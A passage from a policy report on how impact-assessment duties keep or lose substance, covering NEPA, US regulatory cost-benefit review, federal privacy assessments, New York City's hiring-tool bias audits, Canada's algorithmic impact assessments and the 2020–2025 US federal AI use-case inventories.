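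Supporters and critics of the ruling both assume that lawsuits had made agencies take environmental impact statements seriously. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, an essay from the libertarian Cato Institute, supports the ruling on the grounds that some lower courts had turned a purely procedural duty into a powerful tool for defeating infrastructure projects. Mills, in *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews*, quotes a critic who says that agencies now proceed as if NEPA were "meaningless". If the shared assumption is right, later statements should first start leaving out material such as the effects of other projects that a new railway or pipeline makes possible.

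### Cost-benefit analysis of regulations

The clearest change of official purpose happened in regulation. In 1981 President Reagan issued Executive Order 12291, whose declared aims included reducing the burden of regulation. It required agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of major new rules and, where the law allowed, to regulate only if the benefits outweighed the costs. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviewed the agencies' analyses. Many supporters of regulation thought the order's purpose was to stop rules, and expected a Democratic president to scrap the procedure.

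The Clinton administration wanted agencies to do more, but it kept a procedure designed to restrain them. Executive Order 12866, which replaced Reagan's order in 1993, retained both the cost-benefit analysis and OIRA's review and presented them as a way to make regulation work better, including rules that protect health and the environment. Benefits now had to "justify" costs, and agencies could give weight to things they couldn't price, such as fairness. Much the same happened to the federal AI rules in 2025, with the politics reversed.

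Did the analysis survive as well? The most useful scores come from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. The Mercatus Center's *Assessing the Quality of Regulatory Analysis* describes the method. Evaluators gave each proposed rule a mark on a six-point scale for each of 12 criteria, in three groups:

- **Openness:** whether an interested citizen could find the analysis, understand it and check its data and assumptions.
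- **Analysis:** how well the agency defined the problem and the intended outcomes, considered alternatives and estimated costs and benefits.
- **Use:** how far the analysis affected the rule, and whether the agency planned to track the results.

The marks for use come closest to testing whether an analysis affected the decision. But evaluators work from an agency's documents, and an agency that chose a rule before writing the analysis can still describe its decision as based on evidence.

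In *Continuity, change, and priorities*, Ellig, McLaughlin and Morrall (2013) used these scores to compare the Bush and Obama administrations. They studied the economically significant rules (roughly, those with effects of $100 million a year or more) that executive agencies proposed in 2008, 2009 and 2010. They divided the rules into three periods: Bush's last year; Obama's first months, when OIRA had an acting head; and the period after the Senate confirmed Cass Sunstein as OIRA's head in September 2009.

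The quality of the analyses was generally low and varied widely from rule to rule. It hardly varied between presidents, and Sunstein's arrival made no visible difference. The exception was a batch of poorly analysed rules that the Bush administration rushed out before leaving office. *Regulating at Midnight*, by Ellig, McLaughlin and Morrall, attributes both the poorer analysis and the weaker use of it to the rush, and dates the problem to rules proposed after 1 June 2008.

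The quality of the analysis depended far more on the kind of rule than on who was president. In *Trickle-down Regulatory Impact Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), Ellig and colleagues summarize their own results. Rules that required or banned something had better analysis than rules about how the government spends or collects money. Environmental and homeland security rules also had better analysis than those on civil rights, the economy, or health and safety. This held even after the researchers accounted for which agency wrote the rule, so some fields may have better methods to draw on.

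Politics had one effect that the averages didn't show. Using a survey that placed agencies on a scale from liberal to conservative, Ellig and colleagues found that under Bush the more liberal agencies, such as the Labor Department, tended to produce better analyses. Under Obama the more conservative ones did, and they also made stronger claims to have used the analysis in their decisions. Ellig and colleagues suspect that an agency whose outlook matches the president's doesn't have to work as hard to get a rule past OIRA. OIRA seems to have asked harder questions of agencies that the White House trusted less, even though it was applying the same order. This is a plausible inference, but they didn't observe OIRA's conversations with the agencies.

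The study can't show what rewriting the purpose did, because both governments it compares worked under Clinton's order and its scores begin 15 years after that order replaced Reagan's. It does show that the procedure was still producing some real analysis long afterwards. Of the four rival predictions, continuation by routine fits best, though much of the routine work was poor.

### One privacy law, two departments

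Under the E-Government Act of 2002, a US federal agency that builds or buys a computer system holding information about identifiable people must first carry out a privacy impact assessment, have a senior official review it and, if practicable, publish it. In its 2003 guidance, OMB asked agencies to describe the threats to privacy, the alternatives, the ways to reduce each risk and the choices they had made as a result of the assessment.

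The duty began under a government with little interest in enforcing it. Clinton had appointed a chief counsellor for privacy at OMB, but George W. Bush did not keep the post, and a policy analyst with limited authority took over the work. Bamberger and Mulligan report that, by OMB's count for 2006, agencies lacked a complete and current assessment for 16% of the systems that needed one, and the Defense Department lacked one for 63%. The State Department reported assessments for 151% of its systems, evidently because it used different definitions.

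Bamberger and Mulligan wanted to know why the same law produced such uneven work, so they compared two departments that were both considering radio frequency identification (RFID). RFID uses a small chip that a machine can read from a distance. The State Department planned to put the chips in US passports, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planned to put them in the entry and exit forms that foreign visitors carried at land borders, as part of the US-VISIT program.

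The State Department's passport assessment was seven paragraphs on a page and a half. It didn't mention RFID or identify any privacy risk, although officials had been discussing "skimming", in which a stranger reads the chip without the owner's knowledge, since January 2003. The department didn't ask for tests of the passport's vulnerability until February 2005, several months after finishing the assessment. After public criticism, it added shielding to the cover, a locking code and encryption, but by then it was too late to ask whether a passport needed a radio chip. The launch slipped by a year.

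DHS published two assessments for US-VISIT, of eight and thirty-three pages. They explained how the system worked and where the data went, and set out each threat to privacy with the measures against it. The department's privacy officer met privacy and immigration groups, and their concerns affected later assessments and the design itself. OMB's guidance had left agencies free to skip the assessment for systems that held only foreigners' data, so DHS was doing more than it had to. (It wasn't a model in every way, and one senator complained that the department should have finished the assessment before developing the system.)

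DHS abandoned the RFID plan in 2007 because a tag at the border showed that a form had left the country, but not that the person who had entered with it had left too. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the privacy process greatly helped to expose such problems, but congressional auditors were also examining the technology, and the department was running its own trials.

Their explanation for the contrast starts with Nuala O'Connor Kelly, the DHS privacy officer. Congress had created the post by statute, the first of its kind in the federal government. Kelly was a respected privacy professional who reported directly to the secretary, Tom Ridge, and had his support. Kelly also interpreted the job's powers broadly, treating the law's mention of an annual report to Congress as a right to speak to Congress, the press and the public without the department or the White House editing what the office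 said. At the State Department, an assistant secretary with many other duties was formally responsible for privacy.

Kelly then hired lawyers, technologists and people who knew how government worked, and placed privacy officers inside the operating units, including US-VISIT. Most agencies' privacy offices had grown out of units that handled records requests and legal notices, but Kelly's staff could question a design and propose another one. Kelly also persuaded Ridge to set up an outside committee of privacy and security experts, mostly from business and universities, and DHS officials had to explain their projects to it.

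This account of how an assessment gets done properly is convincing, but two cases can't show which advantage mattered most, because DHS had all of them and the State Department had none. DHS was also a new department, without settled habits to overcome. US-VISIT wasn't typical of DHS either. By the 2006 count, the department lacked a complete and current assessment for 76% of the systems that needed one, a worse record than the Defense Department's.

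### Courts, reviewers, experts and leaders

Court review has the longest record of the possible explanations for lasting quality, since agencies made environmental review part of their ordinary work only after judges began to stop projects. But its reach is limited. Adelman and Glicksman report estimates that about 94% of NEPA decisions fall under "categorical exclusions", which exempt routine kinds of action. Another 5% get a short assessment and only 1% get a full statement. Plaintiffs filed fewer than 15 cases a year against exclusions. About two-thirds of all district court cases targeted just five agencies, all responsible for public land, water or wildlife, so fear of a lawsuit explains careful work at the Forest Service better than at the Defense Department. An agency can also reduce its exposure to lawsuits by reclassifying its actions. The Bureau of Land Management and the Forest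 Service both widened their exclusions in 2006 and 2007.

The US-VISIT assessments were good without court enforcement. When Bamberger and Mulligan wrote, nobody had ever challenged a privacy assessment in court. Later lawsuits don't seem to have changed the duty much. The advocacy group EPIC sued DHS in 2011 and obtained an assessment and related records, according to EPIC's *Privacy Impact Assessments*. In 2024, EPIC's *APA Comments* still described a "consistent failure" by agencies to comply. EPIC has an interest in saying so, but a lawsuit that makes an agency release a document is in any case a much weaker threat than an injunction that halts a highway project.

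Outside reviewers have a mixed record. OIRA reviews the analysis behind every economically significant rule from the executive agencies, yet the quality is generally low, so having a reviewer does not guarantee good analysis. A reviewer with a reason to be suspicious seems to help. The DHS committee probably deserves less credit for the US-VISIT assessments than Bamberger and Mulligan give it, because both assessments date from 2004 and the department announced the committee's first members in February 2005. The committee may well have sharpened later scrutiny of the program. Reviewers inside the executive branch also depend on the government in power. Bush let the privacy post at OMB lapse, and EPA stopped grading impact statements in October 2018. NRDC, an environmental group, criticizes the EPA change in *EPA Clouds Transparency for Environmental Impact Statements* because the grades had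 been useful to the press and public.

Expert staff seem necessary, but they weren't enough. Some of the State Department's privacy officials had impressive experience, but they lacked the standing to insist on anything better than a page-and-a-half passport assessment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found the same weakness in 2022, two decades after the law. Agencies didn't always start privacy assessments early enough to affect decisions, and their privacy offices didn't know about every system that held personal data and couldn't hold other staff accountable for doing the assessments. These are problems of authority that more training for privacy staff would not solve.

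Kelly apparently made a great difference at DHS, while Sunstein, who had plenty of standing, made none that the scores could detect. Their jobs were different. Sunstein ran an established office that reviewed other people's analyses. Kelly was inside the department that wrote the assessments while it was working out its routines, and used the position to hire staff and create a committee. Kelly's influence came largely from changing the institution, which is what Ellig and colleagues recommend. They conclude that changing institutions would improve quality more than changing the people in charge, and Ellig repeated the point after further work on the scores.

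The arrangement was also fragile. After Kelly resigned, the post stood empty for ten months. A new secretary, Michael Chertoff, had set up a central policy office that took authority from the privacy office. The next privacy officer, Hugo Teufel, had less experience of privacy policy and took a narrower view of the role. All this happened under the same statute and the same president. Bamberger and Mulligan therefore wanted Congress to make the privacy officer independent by law and have the officer report directly to both the secretary and Congress. A 2007 bill would have given the DHS officer access to all the department's documents and required a report whenever the department transferred or removed the officer. It would have protected someone like Kelly, but the secretary could still have appointed someone less inclined to use the powers.

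## Canada and New York City: weak compliance without a change of purpose

AI assessments can lack substance even when their official purpose hasn't changed. New York City has enforced a requirement to audit hiring software since 2023, and Canada has required assessments of its government's automated decisions since 2019. The official reasons for both requirements have changed little. If assessments there are often missing or uninformative, then uninformative US federal assessments in 2026 are weak evidence that the 2025 change of purpose made them worse.

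### An audit duty that employers can opt out of

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for a job or promotion. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor to test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and can impose fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

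The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds. An employer that gives the software's score the same weight as an interview is therefore outside the law and needs no audit, even if another company using the same product does.

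The employer decides whether the law applies to it and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided. US federal officials have similar discretion over what counts as high-impact, but they must put it in writing when they exclude a listed use.

An audit must report an impact ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. The ratio is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the share of the most-selected group. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 200 men and 180 women. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

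US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it or any other minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested the law from a job seeker's point of view a few months after enforcement began. They recruited 155 Cornell University students, trained them to recognize the documents, and had them search 391 employers' websites for up to half an hour each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about any documents the students had missed.

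The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time. Most employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates, so the results reflect professional jobs better than warehouse or restaurant jobs.

The study doesn't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because an employer may have no posted audit for several reasons. It may not use hiring software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may be waiting for an auditor, or have put the report somewhere the students didn't look. It may also have paid for an audit, disliked the results and kept them private, which the law forbids. An outsider can't tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count employers who comply but not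 those who don't. Of the 26 employers that answered their letter, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

The published audits looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But an employer with a bad ratio has a reason not to publish it, since the report could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost more than the city's fines. In a companion study, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. It may have done so to hide the ratios, or because it had stopped using the tool.

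### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organizations. These results were less favorable, with 53% of the audits containing at least one ratio below 0.8. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a single audit can report dozens of ratios and the later sample covers another year of audits.

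The more serious problem is that the ratios leave out applicants whose sex or race is unknown. There were such applicants in 83% of the audits, and in several they far outnumbered the rest. In the invented example, suppose another 100 applicants did not state their sex. The published impact ratio would still be 0.9. But if all 100 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would fall to 180 / 500, or 36%, and the actual ratio would be 0.72. If the tool advanced all 100 women instead, the ratio would be 1.12.

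Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, and found that the true ratio could have been below 0.8 in 70% of cases. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for a test meant to detect bias.

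Some audits used little or no data from the employer's own hiring. The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too little data from real use, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will show roughly equal treatment of every group, however the tool treats real candidates. Even audits based on real applicants may pool data from many employers, with little or none from the company that posts the report. These employers fit the earlier research on decoupling because they carry out the policy but learn almost nothing about bias.

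Auditors also calculated impact ratios inconsistently. A ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the selection rate of the most-selected group, yet 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1, mostly because auditors had excluded some groups when choosing the comparison. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Employers that had stopped using their tools wouldn't need a new report, so the 12 missing successors are not necessarily violations.

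### The enforcing agency's own checks

A regulator that can demand documents could resolve many of these ambiguities. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement ineffective.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so the auditors called the city's 311 helpline to make some. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls were misdirected and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. DCWP had received very few complaints, and Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in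 Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that DCWP hadn't checked whether its intake system was picking them up.

DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same 32, including doubts about the auditors' independence and the data. DCWP had a workbook for such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it used neither for this one. Because all 32 companies had posted something, the review would have missed any employer that had hidden its audit.

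In its reply, DCWP said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak, because an agency that can't receive complaints reliably and overlooks problems in the files it opens would see little evidence either way. The second point is more persuasive, but it is unrelated to the law's official purpose, which never changed.

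### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada is a closer comparison for the US federal rules because its government also assesses its own systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, which the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes as decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before using such a system. The department must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

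The assessment is a questionnaire whose current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questions cover the system's design, algorithm and data, the type of decision and the likely impact. Riskier answers raise the score, and good enough answers about mitigation can lower it. The score places the system at one of four impact levels.

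At every level, the department must test the data and the model for accuracy and bias before launch and keep the data traceable, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarizes. From level II up, experts must also review the system, and the department must publish their findings before launch. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

Tying the effort to the risk seems sensible, but the department that wants the system also answers the scoring questions, and a lower score means less work. A system that belongs at level II but scores at level I skips peer review, so the reviewers who might have noticed the mistake never see it. Some answers also record plans rather than completed work. According to *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), which compares several such forms, the privacy section asks whether the team *intends* to complete a separate privacy assessment.

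The government's own reviewers have found faults in the directive. The secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper that did not represent the official view, listed scope, periodic review, peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges and risks. The amendments that followed in April 2023 extended the directive to internal services and required departments to publish both the assessment and the peer review findings before launch. This suggests that some information had been reaching people outside government too late to be useful.

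Counting the missing assessments is as hard in Canada as in New York. In November 2025, the government published its first register of federal AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies, and found that 86% of the systems served internal users. Many of these may never contribute to a decision about anyone's rights, so dividing the number of published assessments by 409 would give a meaningless compliance rate. The register fields listed in the study include a system's capabilities, vendor and data sources, but not its impact level, so a reader who can't find an assessment may not know whether one was required.

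The same study found that the register contained a good deal of information about technology but little about staff training, uncertainty or the discretion of the officials who use it. It warns that such disclosure could turn accountability into a performance. The concern is reasonable, but the study examined the register and did not grade the impact assessments, which could be better or worse. The evidence that assessments are thin is therefore much stronger for New York. For Canada, there is good evidence of gaps in the rules and in public information, but much less about the quality of the completed assessments.

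### Harm prevented and lessons learned

Defenders of these duties can reply that published files don't show the duties' main benefit, because an employer that gives up a tool has no audit to post. This does seem to happen. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some New York employers avoided such tools altogether, even without enforcement. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used hiring software elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers stop and discuss whether they need the tools.

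An empty webpage doesn't show whether an employer dropped a biased tool or ignored the law. Dropping a tool also doesn't necessarily reduce discrimination, since the people who read the applications instead may be more biased than the software, and no law requires them to publish an impact ratio. A few examples show that deterrence happens, but not how often. To find out how often, researchers would have to ask employers which tools they considered and rejected, and preferably see the correspondence.

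Another reply is that new duties take time to have an effect. Canada has revised its directive repeatedly, and the questionnaire has grown since an earlier version, which had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. Longer forms don't guarantee better answers, but the 2023 amendments addressed faults reviewers had identified. Some of the work may also be very recent, since *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting a US risk framework to Canada, gives June 24, 2026 as the compliance deadline for existing systems.

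In New York, DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, as Timko and Schmidt report. It promised to handle complaints better and review bias audits more thoroughly, but declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, more money and staff, and a research division. Algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. If the bias audits now improve, it will be because of enforcement, under a law whose purpose has not changed.

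## 2020 to 2024: the first US federal inventories and the rights and safety rules

A December 2020 order required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI, but the agencies didn't have to apply detailed safeguards to the risky ones until December 2024. The system had barely started when the administration changed seven weeks later, so there is little earlier practice against which to judge whether federal assessments lost substance in 2025.

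### An order to adopt AI and earn trust

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on December 3, 2020. The White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government* presented it as guidance for adopting AI in ways that would improve services and foster public trust. The order (Federal Register, 2020) says that adoption "will depend significantly on public trust", so agencies must protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties when they use AI. The Biden administration later put more weight on protection for its own sake. When OMB rewrote the rules in 2025 to speed adoption, it partly returned to the reasoning of 2020.

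The order set out nine principles, including that AI should be accurate, secure and regularly tested, and that its benefits should significantly outweigh its risks. Its main practical requirement was a yearly public inventory of current and planned uses. It didn't prescribe an impact assessment or an independent reviewer. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and independent regulators were exempt, and agencies could leave out most research and any AI built into ordinary commercial products.

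While compiling the inventory, agencies also had to check whether the AI they already used complied with the order. This check was the closest the order came to a risk assessment. Within 120 days, agencies had to write a plan to fix or retire any AI that did not comply, and then "strive" to carry it out within another 180 days, if they had the resources.

Congress then required the inventory in the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2023. Agencies would therefore still have to produce it if a later president revoked the order.

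### Missing and incomplete lists

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) looked for public evidence that agencies had carried out 45 requirements from the 2020 order, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and an earlier order on AI leadership. They could confirm fewer than 40% of them.

The researchers started with a directory of 278 agencies and removed the exempt ones, which left 220. In late 2022, more than half a year after the inventories were due, they looked for each agency's inventory at the web address the government had prescribed, on the wider web, on the agency's own site and in the AI.gov library. They found no inventory for 168 of the 220 agencies, or 76%.

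Many of the 168 may have had no AI to list, so Lawrence and colleagues also looked at 49 agencies that an earlier survey had identified as using or trying out machine learning by 2019. Of these, 23 (47%) had no inventory.

The published lists had gaps too. The Energy Department listed 45 uses from three offices, but none from its fossil energy office, which had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020. DHS left out the facial recognition service that Customs and Border Protection uses to check travellers, although the agency had a public website about it and had published six privacy impact assessments under the older privacy duty. A missing entry therefore doesn't prove that nobody had assessed the system.

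Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership, along with vague instructions that left unclear, for example, whether an agency without AI had to file anything. They add that agencies may have paid less attention to an order from a president about to leave office. If so, the approaching change of government weakened the procedure before it began, but the study couldn't test this. After they released their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation. Some may have been about to do so anyway, though the timing fits Short and Toffel's finding that organizations keep their commitments better when somebody is watching.

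GAO, the congressional auditor, could check the published inventories against the agencies' own data and interviews with officials. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 current or planned uses for fiscal year 2022, about 200 of which were in operation. Five inventories were complete. The other 15 had missing or inaccurate information, such as no indication of whether a tool was planned or already in use. Two inventories included tools that the agencies later decided were not AI.

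GAO also followed up on the requirement that agencies fix or retire AI that fell short of the order. In mid-2024, its recommendation to write a plan for doing so was still open at six or more agencies, including DHS, Commerce, the Interior and Health and Human Services (HHS). GAO closes a recommendation only after confirming that the agency has acted, so some agencies may have done more than the record shows. But three and a half years after the order, they couldn't show that they had a plan. DHS sent GAO its 2023 inventory as evidence of improvement, but GAO found that gaps remained.

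OMB also missed the October 2021 deadline Congress had set for guidance on agencies' use of AI, and it still hadn't issued the guidance when GAO reported in December 2023. Until then, agencies had nine broad principles and little instruction on how to test a system against them.

### Two risk categories and two tests

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 was much broader than its predecessor. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes the order as aiming to increase innovation and competition while preserving privacy and reducing discrimination and job disruption. The order's main effects on federal agencies were a Chief AI Officer in each one and new rules from OMB.

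OMB issued the rules on March 28, 2024, in the memo known as M-24-10. GAO later judged that they met most of what Congress had asked for in 2020. They applied to two kinds of AI:

- **Rights-impacting AI:** the output serves as a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organization, with a legal or similarly significant effect on, for example, their civil liberties, job prospects or access to public services.
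- **Safety-impacting AI:** the output produces an action, or serves as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

OMB also listed 14 purposes that it presumed to affect safety, such as controlling dams or steering vehicles, and 14 that it presumed to affect rights, such as identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and detecting fraud against government services. The test for these lists was broader, and the presumption applied to a listed use if the agency used AI, or expected to use it, "to control or significantly influence" the outcome.

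The difference matters for the invented benefits tool. Suppose a flag only opens a review, and a caseworker then reads the file and decides independently. The flag may not be a principal basis for that decision, but it determines whose claim gets reviewed, so it probably has a significant influence on the outcome. The agency would have to treat the tool as rights-impacting unless its Chief AI Officer found, in a written risk assessment of that particular system, that it didn't meet the narrower definition. The officer couldn't delegate this decision, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

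Both definitions in M-24-10 used "principal basis" as the test in 2024, and the broader phrase "control or significantly influence" applied only to the lists of presumed cases. An official who wanted to exclude a listed use could already argue that a human made the real decision. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, oversimplifies the change by describing "control or significantly influence" as the 2024 test and "principal basis" as the 2025 test.

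### The safeguards and the deadline

M-24-10 set nine minimum practices for both safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI, and six more for rights-impacting AI. The nine included the impact assessment, testing, independent review, monitoring and staff training that the current rules also require. The rest covered new risks, human oversight and public notice. Agencies had to repeat the tests and carry out a human review at least once a year.

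The six additional practices mostly concerned the people a system affected. Agencies had to check whether a system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, reduce harmful disparities, and keep monitoring for discrimination. They had to consult affected communities and tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. Where practicable, they also had to offer a human review and a way to opt out. Fraud detection was exempt from the opt-out requirement, so claimants couldn't have opted out of the benefits tool. But if their claim was deemed fraudulent, the agency would normally have had to tell them and explain how to contest the finding.

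These rules went further than the environmental law, which allows an agency to approve a harmful project once it has described the harm. OMB told agencies not to use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks and tests showed that it would work and that the agency had dealt with the risks. But each agency weighed the benefits and risks itself, and OMB set no acceptable error rate. The memo also states that it creates no rights for the public, so agencies had little reason to fear the kind of lawsuit that had enforced environmental review.

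Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to comply or stop using the system. A Chief AI Officer could waive a practice on the same grounds as under the current rules. An agency could also ask OMB, by October 15, to extend the deadline for a particular use by up to a year. It had to explain why it couldn't comply in time, how it was limiting the risks in the meantime, and how it would eventually carry out all the practices. OMB would not renew an extension.

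In the months before the deadline, some agencies were still setting up their procedures. The Department of Justice wrote in its compliance plan that it was "standing up" an impact assessment process modelled on its long-standing privacy reviews. This was a sensible model, but the record of federal privacy assessments suggests that it guaranteed little. The privacy group EPIC reviewed 31 agencies' plans in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*. Of the five themes it identified, the only positive one was that many agencies had adopted a risk management framework from the government's standards institute. The government was also still recruiting people with AI-related skills. Brookings reports that the government expected to hire around 250 by summer 2024 and planned for another 500 in the year from that September.

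### 206 extensions for 227 uses

The first count under the new rules came out in mid-December 2024. According to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024), 37 agencies reported 1,757 uses, compared with 710 in the previous year's consolidated list. They classed 227 as affecting rights or safety. GAO had counted about 1,200 uses for fiscal year 2022, so the fall to 710 and the rise to 1,757 are probably due in large part to changes in what agencies counted and published.

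Of the 227 risky uses, 206 (91%) had received an extension, according to the federal Chief Information Officers Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). Agencies therefore did not yet have to choose between complying and stopping those uses. The practices they most often wanted more time for included independent evaluation and the impact assessment, both central to the procedure. When OMB decided on requests, it considered the agency's reasons, its plans for reducing risk, and whether switching off the AI would interrupt critical government services.

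A month later, the federal chief information officer, Martorana (2025), gave a much more favorable account in *AI in Action*. Martorana reported that by the same date, December 16, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the risky uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%, and that nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for appealing or opting out. Martorana also wrote that OMB granted extensions "in select cases", but the number was 206 out of 227.

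Both sets of figures can be correct, because a use with an extension could still have a completed impact assessment. An extension could cover a single practice, so a system might have a finished assessment but no appeal process. Agencies also had to request extensions by mid-October and may have finished some of the work in the following two months. If more than 80% of the 227 uses had an impact assessment, at least 182 did. Only 21 uses had no extension, so at least 161 of the 206 uses with extensions must also have had a completed assessment.

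But Martorana's percentages come from the agencies' own answers to a form. Das and colleagues count 62 fields in the 2024 form, up from 10 in 2023. In OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), the questions about impact assessments, testing and independent evaluation were multiple-choice, and the key risks went into a text field, much as in the 2025 form. Another question covered whether staff had made performance metrics available for review, but only for review within the agency.

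The instructions were strict in some respects. Agencies had to include a use when in doubt and keep retired systems on the list, and they could not withhold an entry to avoid embarrassment. These rules should have made the inventories more complete, but they did less to show whether an assessment had any content.

### What DHS disclosed

Inventory entries could vary widely, as those from DHS did. The descriptions here come from Vota's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an analysis produced with the help of an AI model, so the details may not be fully reliable.

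One entry was for the Hurricane Score, a model used by the immigration enforcement agency ICE. It estimates how likely a person released from detention into a monitoring program is to break the program's rules, based on factors such as past violations and time in the program. DHS classed it as rights-impacting and said officers treat the score as one of many inputs. Vota found no false positive rate, validation study or comparison between demographic groups in the public entry. ICE may have had all of these in its files, but without seeing them, an outsider can't tell whether people with high scores usually break the rules.

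The list also included SmartLINK, an app that matches a person's face to a stored photo when they check in remotely. DHS classed it as rights-impacting even though it described the app's output as not the primary basis for decisions about individual rights. DHS may have done so because of the broader test for presumed cases, since OMB's list of those cases included biometric and location monitoring in immigration. If so, the rules covered a system that the narrower definition might well have missed.

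The ARGOS entry was the most informative of the three. ARGOS searches public data for signs of fraud by companies that use the government's system for checking workers' eligibility. DHS listed specific ways it could go wrong: search engines may favour some sources over others, the tool may be less accurate in some industries, and it can misread the tone of a text. Whoever wrote this list had evidently thought about this particular tool rather than filled in a template. But DHS didn't say in the entry what it had done about these weaknesses, or what happens to a company that ARGOS wrongly flags.

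This was better than the 2022 inventory, which had omitted a well-known facial recognition system. DHS had made real progress in coverage and in thinking about risks. The entries that Vota describes contain much less evidence of test results or of changes that resulted from them.

### Agency by agency in January 2025

The December figures left out an important agency. By January 23, 2025, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) had grown to 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, and the number of risky uses had risen from 227 to 351. The increase of 124 is exactly the number that the Justice Department reported, so its uses were almost certainly missing from the earlier total. The counts for some of the agencies were:

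| Agency | All uses | Rights- or safety-impacting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 145 | 63% |
| Justice | 240 | 124 | 52% |
| Homeland Security | 183 | 34 | 19% |
| Agency for International Development | 137 | 17 | 12% |
| Social Security Administration | 23 | 9 | 39% |
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 4 | 1% |
| Interior | 180 | 0 | 0% |
| Commerce | 57 | 0 | 0% |

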